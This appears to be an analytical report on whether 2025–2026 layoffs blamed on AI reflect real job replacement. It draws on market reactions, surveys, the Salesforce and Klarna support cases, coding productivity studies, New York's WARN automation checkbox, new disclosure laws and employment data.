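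Cisco's rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the layoffs, because the company published excellent results on the same day. It also forecast revenue of up to $16.9 billion for the next quarter, more than Wall Street expected, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune put Cisco's market value at over $450 billion, so a 17 percent rise to that level added about $65 billion. Even if investors valued each dollar of annual payroll savings at $20, savings of $1 billion a year would explain less than a third of that gain. Block had also raised its profit forecast when it announced its layoffs.

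Studies of many companies are more informative than a few successes. The Financial Times looked at a year of announcements in which companies cited AI as a factor in job cuts. Briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) summarizes CNBC's findings from following 23 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, described how he and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Particle News summarizes a study in which the bank Goldman Sachs looked ahead to 2026.

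| Analysis | Layoffs studied | What happened to the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | AI cited as a factor | Fewer than half rose the next day. They trailed the Nasdaq by almost 10% over 30 trading days |
| CNBC | Explicitly tied to AI, at 23 companies | 13 (56%) were below their announcement-day price on May 15, 2026 |
| Ma and colleagues | Announced as caused by AI | The average change was close to zero. More than half fell or barely moved |
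| Goldman Sachs | Presented as automation or restructuring | They fell about 2% on average, and more after "restructuring" |

CNBC's figure is the weakest evidence of the four. If each company's shares were equally likely to be up or down, there would be about a one-in-three chance that 13 or more of the 23 were down. The figure also combines very different periods, since Salesforce had announced its layoffs the previous September and Nike in January. The summary's average fall of around 25 percent covers only the companies whose shares fell. One of its examples, the freelance marketplace Fiverr, isn't in the S&P 500.

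The Financial Times' next-day figure and Ma's average are better tests of the first premise because they leave less time for other news to affect share prices. Both suggest that investors do not reliably reward AI layoffs. A few companies gained a great deal, but most of those that announced such layoffs did not.

### What executives could have expected

Executives may still have wanted to please investors, despite that disappointment. They had to choose their words before they knew how the market would react, and one famous success may have influenced them more than the average result. After Block's announcement, Amber Kanwar, who hosts an investing podcast, suggested that the head of a struggling software company might look at it "as a model". Atlassian announced its cut less than two weeks later. The timing suggests that Block influenced Atlassian, but Atlassian may have been planning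 the layoffs before Block's shares jumped, and Autodesk had already announced its own in January.

Companies that cut jobs may also be weaker than those that don't, in which case their shares could do badly whatever they say about the layoffs. Goldman Sachs found that companies announcing cuts had weaker profit growth than others in their industries, and that their debt, interest costs and capital expenditure were growing faster. If investors expect a software company to lose customers, its shares might fall 12 percent in a month without an AI layoff announcement but only 10 percent with one, so the announcement would have helped even though the shares fell.

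A related problem with the Nasdaq comparison is that large companies dominate the index, and several of them were benefiting from AI spending while fear of AI hurt software companies. A software company could trail the Nasdaq by 10 percent simply because its whole industry did. It would be fairer to compare each company with similar ones that did not announce layoffs.

Even that would not quite answer an executive's question, which is whether to blame AI or admit to overhiring when the company needs to dismiss 1,000 people for ordinary reasons. Blaming AI may be the better choice even if the company's shares fall either way. Goldman's finding that shares fell further when companies cited "restructuring" fits this idea, although those companies may simply have been in more trouble. None of the four analyses compares the same layoff with and without the AI label, which is what the first premise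 is about.

### The survey in which 59 percent admitted it

A survey by Resume.org, a website for building résumés, offers more direct evidence about motives. Resume.org surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025 and published the results on January 6 in a press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026). HR Dive reports that 59 percent said their company framed layoffs or hiring slowdowns as driven by AI "because it plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints. That total is made up of 17 percent who said the description fitted their company exactly and 42 percent who said it fitted somewhat.

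The figure combines layoffs with hiring freezes and covers all industries. It doesn't measure false explanations for layoffs, although it is often quoted as if it did. Hiring managers may know how their company explains a layoff without knowing why its executives ordered it. "Stakeholders" can mean employees and customers as well as investors. The managers answered before almost all of the 2026 layoffs.

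Managers who emphasize AI may still be describing a real effect. In the same survey, 45 percent said AI had had little or no impact on staffing at their company, and 9 percent said it had fully replaced certain roles. If all 1,000 managers answered both questions, between 4 and 45 percent worked at companies that emphasized AI even though it had had little or no impact on staffing. That range is too wide to show whether outright relabeling was rare or very common.

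Gartner's *A CCO’s Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that less than 1 percent of layoffs in 2025 resulted directly from AI productivity gains. In Challenger's count, employers attributed nearly 5 percent of job cuts in the first 11 months of that year to AI. If the two figures are comparable, productivity gains explain at most about a fifth of the cuts attributed to AI. The rest would include cuts made to pay for AI, cuts made in anticipation of it, and cuts made for other reasons but attributed to AI.

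Schloetzer told Quartz that companies could settle much of the uncertainty about AI's role in layoffs by giving numbers. In his example, an employer cutting 500 jobs would attribute about 150 to automating specific office tasks and 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. Atlassian, Autodesk and Cisco gave no such breakdown in their notices to staff.

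## Customer support and programming: where AI does the work that was cut

The best evidence that AI has taken over employees' work comes from customer support and programming. In both jobs, companies can count what AI produces, such as answered questions or changes to code, and compare it with what people produced before.

### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, made one of the boldest claims. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that AI agents and human staff had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. The agents run on Agentforce, which Salesforce also sells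 to other companies, so Benioff was advertising a product as well as describing a staffing decision.

The figures seem to fit, but only if we assume that customers would otherwise have taken those 1.5 million conversations to a person. On that assumption, if AI takes half of the conversations, the company needs about half as many people, and 4,000 is 44 percent of 9,000.

Later figures suggest that most of the conversations Agentforce handled would not otherwise have become support cases. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) report in *AI's next act*, a commentary based on Salesforce's own numbers, that Agentforce handled 3 million support conversations in just over a year. The number of support cases fell by only 8 percent over a year, or about 170,000, which is one fewer case for roughly every 17 AI conversations. Customers may be asking the chatbot things they used to look up themselves. The 8 percent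 understates AI's effect, because Salesforce was gaining customers and would otherwise have had more cases. If AI also closed some of the remaining cases, the human workload fell by more than the number of cases did.

The savings also look small for 4,000 jobs. Ferrazzi and Smith put them at $100 million a year, or $25,000 per job. At an illustrative cost of $100,000 a year per support job, $100 million would pay for 1,000 jobs. Salesforce may have subtracted the cost of running the AI, or many of the jobs may have been in countries with low wages. If neither is true, AI accounts for only part of the reduction.

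Few of the 4,000 positions can be traced. In an undated account, Salesforce wrote that it moved "hundreds" of support engineers to growing parts of the business and left other roles unfilled. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, then more than 3,000 positions disappeared in some other way, or Benioff's round numbers were too high. Salesforce also reported in the same account that AI resolved 63 percent of the conversations it handled.

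In February 2026 a Salesforce spokesperson denied that the company had laid off 4,000 employees and attributed the change to redeployment, unfilled vacancies and natural attrition (Bacudo, 2026, *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*). That is compatible with Benioff's earlier statement, since a department can shrink without layoffs. But the spokesperson also said Salesforce "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI", which is much harder to reconcile with Benioff's claim that it needed fewer people because AI was answering customers.

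Salesforce issued the denial after critics argued that Agentforce was unreliable. They cited a home security company whose AI agent sometimes failed to send a satisfaction survey after a customer interaction. The company fixed this with an ordinary automatic trigger. The example shows a weakness in AI agents, but the company didn't need to bring back a person to send the surveys.

Salesforce's support department is therefore a credible example of AI having already replaced workers, but probably in well under 4,000 jobs and with few confirmed layoffs. A company that uses AI to do the work of people who resign may have no layoffs to announce. Using AI for support also need not reduce staff. Mitchell notes that observers contrasted Salesforce with its rival ServiceNow, which had kept its headcount steady even though AI was handling 75 percent of its support queries.

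### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish company that offers "buy now, pay later" loans, made similar claims earlier. It froze hiring in 2023, and by 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was boasting that AI had helped reduce the workforce from 3,800 to 2,000. Gizmodo reports that he called this "natural attrition". In its first month, Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of the company's customer service chats.

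In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again, according to Fortune (2025). The reversal was smaller than it sounds, though critics of AI layoffs often cite it as proof that the technology failed. Klarna had kept several thousand human agents throughout, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. The new recruits were part of a trial in which people work remotely and, like Uber drivers, on demand. McKay reports in *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* that Klarna meant them to eventually replace its outsourced agents.

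Klarna kept using AI for customer support. By early 2026 it estimated that its AI assistant did as much work as 850 full-time agents, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* by the investment research firm Sacra. Klarna was using AI for easy questions and people for valued customers.

Klarna's figures are nevertheless weak evidence that AI replaced the company's own employees. Its workforce shrank by 1,800, while its AI assistant was later said to do the work of about half that many agents. If many of those agents worked for outside contractors, AI would have cut more jobs at the contractors than at Klarna.

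### What AI can do in programming

Progress has been faster and easier to measure in programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and on coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

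A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, and someone has to check which attempts failed. A company therefore can't assume that it can dismiss the people who do those tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks METR uses are "cleaner" than most paid work, because they come with precise instructions and a computer can score the result. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people.

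*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

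The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers later undid did not rise. By April 2026 the company was labeling about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

Not all of the doubling was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with coworkers' output in the same months. In their main estimate, AI raised output per developer by 46 percent. Other methods gave smaller effects, and developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size is uncertain. Because the company had unusually good conditions, including no limit on spending on the tools, the researchers treat their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The gain was concentrated in newer code, and in projects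 begun before 2022 it was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

Cost was no obstacle. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $10,000 a year. For an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, the tool would pay for itself if it raised useful output by just over 4 percent.

Checking the code was a bigger problem. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Each human reviewer still handled about twice as many as before, and more of them approved changes without comment. Reverts would reveal obvious mistakes, but not flaws that take a year to cause trouble. AI had taken over much of the writing and some of the checking, but the company was accepting more code that no employee had examined.

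### Why more code need not mean fewer programmers

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased coding activity more than software releases. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But developers using these tools started 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

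Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily a company can swap one for the other, is 0.25. At that elasticity, if the cost of AI relative to human effort halves, a company uses only about 19 percent more AI for each hour of human work.

The standard formula for such a company shows what this could mean for staffing. Suppose AI and human effort have equal weight, and let A and H be the amounts of each, both starting at 1:

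output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, even unlimited AI raises the company's output by only 26 percent. If the company only wants to maintain its current output, it can cut human effort by at most 21 percent, however much AI it uses. Dismissing half of its programmers would reduce output by at least 37 percent.

The equal weights are an assumption. The elasticity reflects tools and working methods in use by the spring of 2026, and it could rise as companies reorganize. For example, the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its code review to AI within months, which removed part of one such human bottleneck.

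The effect on jobs also depends on how much output the company wants. The table shows how many programmers a company with 100 would need if useful output per person rose by 46 percent, the gain in pull requests, or by 30 percent, the gain in releases.

| Useful output per person | No extra output wanted | 30% more wanted | 60% more wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 30% | 77 | 100 | 123 |
| Up 46% | 68 | 89 | 110 |

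Greater efficiency probably creates less new work in support than in programming. The number of support questions depends mostly on how many customers a company has and how often its product confuses them. Answering faster doesn't create many more questions worth paying someone to answer. A software company usually has a long list of features it would build if programmers were cheaper. But if customers don't spend more time using software, as the app data suggest, many of those features may not bring in enough revenue to justify keeping every programmer.

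The company that He and colleagues studied used AI to produce more code, and more people were writing it. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while output per active developer grew 2.09-fold, so about one and a half times as many people were submitting code. Some of the additional people may have been managers who had returned to programming rather than new hires.

In 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he was reducing support staff but keeping the number of engineers flat because they had become more productive, according to Salesforce Ben, a website for users of the company's software. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reported in June that he credited AI with a 30 percent rise in productivity across the company. One team had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to finish a 231-day migration in 13 days, an unusually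 large gain compared with the company-wide figure.

In August Salesforce announced 133 more layoffs, its third round of the year. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that many of the jobs in the company's notice to Washington state were in engineering, and that its filings did not mention AI. Revenue growth had picked up, so the company was not in obvious trouble. AI could already have taken over the work, with Salesforce preferring not to publicize it, but 133 people are a tiny part of a workforce of about 80,000, and any large company might cut that many in an ordinary reorganization.

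### Did employers have AI ready to do the work?

In January 2026, Forrester accused employers of AI-washing on the grounds that they had no AI ready to do the jobs they cut. *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes weekly conversations between Forrester analysts and clients whose chief executives want to replace 20 percent of the staff with AI. When the analysts ask whether a tested application is ready to do those jobs, "nine out of 10 times" the client says no and has not started on one.

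Forrester's client conversations are a skewed sample rather than a survey, because a company that already has a working system is less likely to ask an adviser how to replace its staff. Forrester also earns money by advising on such projects. But clients have less reason to exaggerate to their adviser than executives do to investors, so the conversations are good evidence that some employers decided on the cuts first and looked for the AI afterwards.

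For software teams, the argument was stronger in January than it is in late 2026. METR (2026) estimated in January that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best programming models, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20. By November, time horizons had reached 27 hours, more than five times as long, although METR had changed its set of tasks. Experience with the tools also matters. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers doubled their output only after about nine months of use. A team just starting in January could have reached that point by October.

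Tech layoffs fell sharply after June while AI tools kept improving. If most of the cuts had been to jobs AI could already do, layoffs should have become more common as AI took on longer tasks. Companies may have cut jobs early in the year that AI could do only later, in which case they anticipated its progress correctly. Companies may also have used the better tools to avoid hiring, which layoff counts don't capture.

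For most other office jobs, Forrester's objection is still persuasive. Autodesk mainly cut sales jobs and Amazon removed layers of management, and neither company has published a measure of that work comparable to a count of pull requests. METR's results show how uneven AI's abilities are. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models by rewarding correct answers when a computer can check the result, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear.

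Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder also pointed out in January that AI was not visible in US productivity statistics, according to *Forrester analyst* (Çıtak, 2026). That counts against the idea that AI had already replaced workers throughout the economy. But little can be inferred from it about support desks and software teams, which are too small a part of the economy to move a national average much.

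### Cuts made whether or not AI paid off

A survey by Gartner (2026), which also sells advice to companies adopting AI, supports the view that many cuts did not depend on the technology's results. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80 percent reported workforce reductions. Companies that had earned a good return on the technology reported reductions about as often as those with modest gains or losses.

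Companies with successful AI projects didn't cut jobs more often than those without, as we would expect if companies usually waited for AI to take over the work first. This suggests many managers were acting on expectations of AI, or cutting for other reasons. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, said many chief executives use layoffs to show quick returns from AI.

The survey can't establish how many cuts were premature. Gartner's announcement compares how often companies reduced their workforces, not by how much, so a company that replaced half its support staff counts the same as one that cut 1 percent. Some of the reductions may have had nothing to do with AI. A company can also earn a good return by selling more with the same staff. The executives answered before the programming tools of 2026 existed.

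Rehiring would be more direct evidence that AI could not do the work. ITPro cites Forrester's finding that 55 percent of companies that replaced staff with automation regretted it, but a company might regret the damage to morale, for example, even if the software works. If a support job moves from Ohio to Manila after an "AI layoff", the work still needed a person, but the company may have wanted lower wages from the start.

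The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30 percent of the workers they replaced with AI, often at much higher cost, according to HRD's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*. Forrester predicts a higher share, half, which makes sense because its figure covers all layoffs attributed to AI, including those in which AI never took over the work. Forrester's forecast will be hard to check because the firm expects employers to rehire quietly.

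## New York's layoff form: what employers say when the state asks

Challenger's count relies on public statements, in which executives choose which reasons to mention. New York State instead asks employers about automation on a form they must file before a large layoff.

The form is a WARN notice, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. The federal law requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off at least 50 people at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. New York's stricter version covers private employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state and requires 90 days' notice to the employees, the state labor department and local officials.

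Not every layoff at such an employer needs a notice. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that a mass layoff requires one if, within 30 days, at least 250 full-time employees lose their jobs, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff at the site. An office of 700 people could therefore dismiss 200 without filing.

### The question about automation

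New York's labor department added a question about automation to its layoff form in March 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul announced the change that January. Employers must indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job cuts. Those that check the box then name the technology, such as AI or robots, in a second menu, according to Entrepreneur.

Under New York's statute, an employer that fails to give the required notice faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day (New York State Senate, *Section 860-H Civil penalty*). It can avoid the penalty by paying employees what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. This can be up to 60 days of back pay and benefits for each person, according to *New York State WARN Act*, a guide from the software company Onwards HR.

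These penalties apply to failing to give notice, and it is unclear whether an employer risks anything by leaving the box blank when it should have checked it. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory. But National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that legislators did not amend the statute when the department changed the form, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer.

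### One checked box

By February 2026, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 employees. None listed AI as the reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* In Challenger's count, employers nationally attributed nearly 5 percent of job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025 to AI. The same share of the employees covered by New York's notices would have been about 1,400 people.

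One company had checked the box by late May. The newsletter essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that the labor department identified it as the coffee company Nespresso. The layoff affected 46 people, about 0.2 percent of the roughly 25,000 workers in the essay's count. Employers elsewhere were citing AI far more often, attributing 75,410 cuts to it from March through May, more than in all of 2025.

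Nespresso had filed its notice on January 13, according to Singla (2026), *Premium Coffee Machine Maker Nespresso to Lay Off 46*, which was early enough to be in the February count. Both reports could be right if Nespresso named some technology other than AI, since the box covers any kind of automation. Singla wrote that the company gave no reason for the layoffs, so the public notice may not show which technology it named. News reports were still repeating the original result in December, including Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

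Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the employers that left the box blank, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). All three had discussed adopting AI tools, but a company can use AI without cutting jobs because of it.

Amazon came closer to contradicting itself. On October 28, 2025, the day it told staff that AI was a reason to be leaner, it filed a notice covering 77 people at a Fifth Avenue office, according to LayoffTracker's *Amazon*. Two days later, its chief executive said the cut was not really AI-driven, which is consistent with Amazon leaving the box blank. Morgan Stanley is harder to judge because Entrepreneur had reported in a headline that the bank planned to lay off 2,000 workers and replace some of them with AI. The bank's blank box conflicts with that report only if it replaced people in New York and had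 to file a notice for them.

### Why employers left the box blank

The simplest explanation is that AI had replaced very few workers in New York, and that companies exaggerate its role in public. AI as Normal Technology takes this view. One of its examples is Snap, the owner of Snapchat, which laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026 and gave AI as the main reason. The layoffs followed an activist investor's campaign for lower costs and included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented reality division. AI as Normal Technology argues that if AI had been the cause, Snap would have cut programmers and similar staff across the company instead of concentrating cuts in one unit.

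A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also suggests that AI rarely replaced workers. Very few businesses in New York and northern New Jersey reported layoffs caused by AI, though some were hiring less because of it, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Answering a research survey carries less risk than naming AI in a government filing, so these employers had less reason to hide AI's role. But counting businesses can miss a large layoff at a single big employer.

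The form's wording could also leave out many cuts that AI did cause. An employer that dismisses people to pay for data centers, or because it lost customers to an AI product, has not automated their jobs. Cuts made in anticipation of AI are less clear, because a bank that dismisses programmers before its new coding system arrives could argue that no automation has happened yet. National Law Review adds that employers may not know whether AI has to be the sole reason or only a contributing one.

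Employers seem to cut jobs in anticipation of AI much more often than because of AI they already use. AI as Normal Technology cites a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21 percent had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI and only 2 percent had made them because of AI they had introduced. If New York employers were similar, many could have cut jobs in anticipation of AI and still left the box blank in good faith.

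Some employers may have left the box blank even though it applied. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned of this before the question existed. Sarah Rodehorst, the chief executive of Onwards HR, later told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, as her company recounts in *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Checking the box can draw unwelcome attention from reporters and unions, while leaving it blank has no clear downside.

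A company whose executives have publicly credited AI has already taken most of the risk to its reputation, so fear of that risk is a weaker explanation for leaving AI off the form. The company may still not want to put the claim in a government record. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that employers may be underreporting but says it has no specific reason to think so.

New York's form also covers only a small share of layoffs nationwide. The 28,300 workers in the February count equal less than 3 percent of the job cuts announced nationally in 2025. Many technology companies have most of their staff in other states, and smaller cuts at large New York offices may not require a notice.

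Even if every employer had answered honestly, only one or two might have checked the box. Gartner estimates that AI productivity gains directly caused less than 1 percent of layoffs, which would be fewer than 283 of these 28,300. The employers in the count averaged about 175 layoffs each, so one or two of them could account for all 283.

The result would be more surprising if replacement had been common. If AI had taken over the dismissed employees' work at eight of the 162 employers, and each had an even chance of checking the box, the probability of at most one checked box would be about 3.5 percent. Either fewer employers had replaced workers with AI, or most that had done so didn't report it. The form doesn't show which, and it provides almost no evidence about jobs cut to pay for AI.

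### Newer disclosure rules

Several other laws and bills would collect more information:

| Measure | What employers report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a layoff is connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | The jobs lost to automation, the tasks involved and the type of technology | Became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect in 2027 |
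| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly figures on jobs lost, created or left unfilled because of AI | Passed both houses in June 2026, but still unsigned in early September |
| New York automation displacement protection act | Advance notice of jobs lost to automation | Still a proposal in May 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, for a public report | Before Congress in December 2026 |

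Connecticut's rule most resembles New York's form, but it is based on a statute. California's more detailed rule, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies when AI or other automated technology causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer has to list the tasks that "will be automated", which suggests that some layoffs made before the automation happens count. Layoffs made to pay for chips probably don't count.

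California did not raise the penalties or lower the size of layoff that requires a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Employers that fail to give notice still face a penalty of up to $500 a day, as in New York. Giella reports that the new rule starts in July 2027, but the rule's text contains no start date, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them.

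New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. They would have to report jobs they chose not to refill because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). That would capture staff reductions like most of Salesforce's, which involved few confirmed layoffs. The requirement to count employees "displaced because of AI" might also cover reallocation, depending on how the labor department defines "displaced." Lawmakers were still urging Hochul to sign the bill on September 4, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

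The Automation Displacement Protection Act would go beyond disclosure. According to National Law Review, employers would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the AI supplier. Affected workers would get a 90-day transition period with continued work, equivalent pay or a place in a retraining program. A willful violation could cost up to $10,000 a day, and an employer that broke the rules could lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years.

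Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. The bill would require private employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, according to Giella. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

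### The legal risk of a false reason

A company that misleads investors about why it cut jobs could face a securities fraud claim. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule, shareholders who sue must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result.

Suppose a software company is losing customers, dismisses 500 people and announces that AI now does their work. If the loss of customers later becomes public and the company's shares fall, investors could argue that the AI explanation concealed the real problem. Their case would be weaker if they claimed only that mentioning AI had inflated the share price, because shares often haven't risen after such announcements.

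Federal law protects many forward-looking statements if the company includes meaningful warnings. "AI will let us work with fewer people" is therefore harder to challenge in court than "AI already answers half our customers' questions", which investors can check against the company's records.

A false reason can also help an employee who sues for discrimination. When there is no direct proof of bias, the employer usually has to give a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee then tries to show that it is a pretext. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination if the employee has made a basic case and the jury disbelieves the employer's explanation.

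An employer might say that AI has replaced a support team, dismiss its oldest members and then advertise the same jobs. The advertisement would cast doubt on the AI explanation and strengthen an age discrimination claim. It would not prove discrimination, since the employer might have blamed AI to hide a budget problem.

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have penalized an employer for falsely blaming a layoff on AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2024 penalties for AI-washing did not concern layoffs. The lawsuit against Workday, a maker of human resources software, is about whether its software discriminated against job applicants.

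A company that tells investors that AI led to its layoffs but leaves New York's box blank gives opposing lawyers an inconsistency to use. It could reply that the form covers automation, while its public statement was about investing in AI. That defense would be harder in California if the company had told investors that AI was replacing the employees, because the new law covers that situation.

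## What employment data show about AI and tech jobs

Press releases and layoff notices depend on what employers choose to disclose. Economists can instead look at payrolls, job postings and unemployment claims. Some compare occupations to see whether employment fell more where AI could do more of the work. Others compare companies to see whether those that bought AI later employed fewer people.

The basic calculation is the same in both cases. Suppose employment since 2022 has fallen 5 percent among programmers and grown 3 percent among plumbers, who do little work that AI can do. The gap is 8 percentage points. Attributing all 8 points to AI assumes that the two occupations would have grown at the same rate without it, and most disputes about these studies are about that assumption.

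Researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. One common ranking uses ratings that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave to the tasks in a US government database of occupations. What AI could do may be far from what employers use it for. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They showed meaningful use for only 33 percent of computing and mathematical tasks, although AI could in theory help with 94 percent.

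Rankings also go out of date as employers change what a job involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) measured the AI exposure of 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure declined from the third quarter of 2023 onward. Employers' shift toward hiring for less exposed jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39 percent. A fixed ranking of occupations would not reflect the change if a company kept hiring "analysts" but gave them different work.

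### Exposed occupations and young workers

The Yale Budget Lab tracks the "occupational mix", the distribution of the country's workers across occupations. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, occupations exposed to AI should be shrinking as a share of all jobs. Yale found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The mix looked much as it had in the early years of the personal computer and the internet. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, reported a similar conclusion from Yale in February.

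A more recent Yale analysis found that layoffs in the information sector, which includes technology and media companies, had been rising since December 2025. Yale could not link the rise directly to AI, The Irish Times reports. The analysis also found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between AI-exposed work and other work.

Unemployment has not clearly risen more among the workers most exposed to AI, either. *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), divides workers into five groups by their exposure. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed.

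These results are good evidence against mass replacement across the economy, but they could easily miss a smaller effect. If Amazon dismisses 1,000 programmers and banks hire them all as programmers, the occupational mix doesn't change. Averages for a whole occupation also reveal little about its youngest workers, who are a small part of it.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of employers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the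 start). Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

Earlier versions of the study reported a decline of 13 percent, using data to July 2025, and then 16 percent, using data to September. Those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each employer. By the simpler calculation, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by 4 percentage points in about a year. The simpler figure is easier to check, but it rules out fewer causes other than AI. The adjusted estimates still show a decline, though they were sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

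The gap came from hiring. Young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, and one would expect the opposite if employers were laying them off to make way for AI. The gap also extended beyond the technology industry. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed it, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. The 19 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many tech layoffs AI caused.

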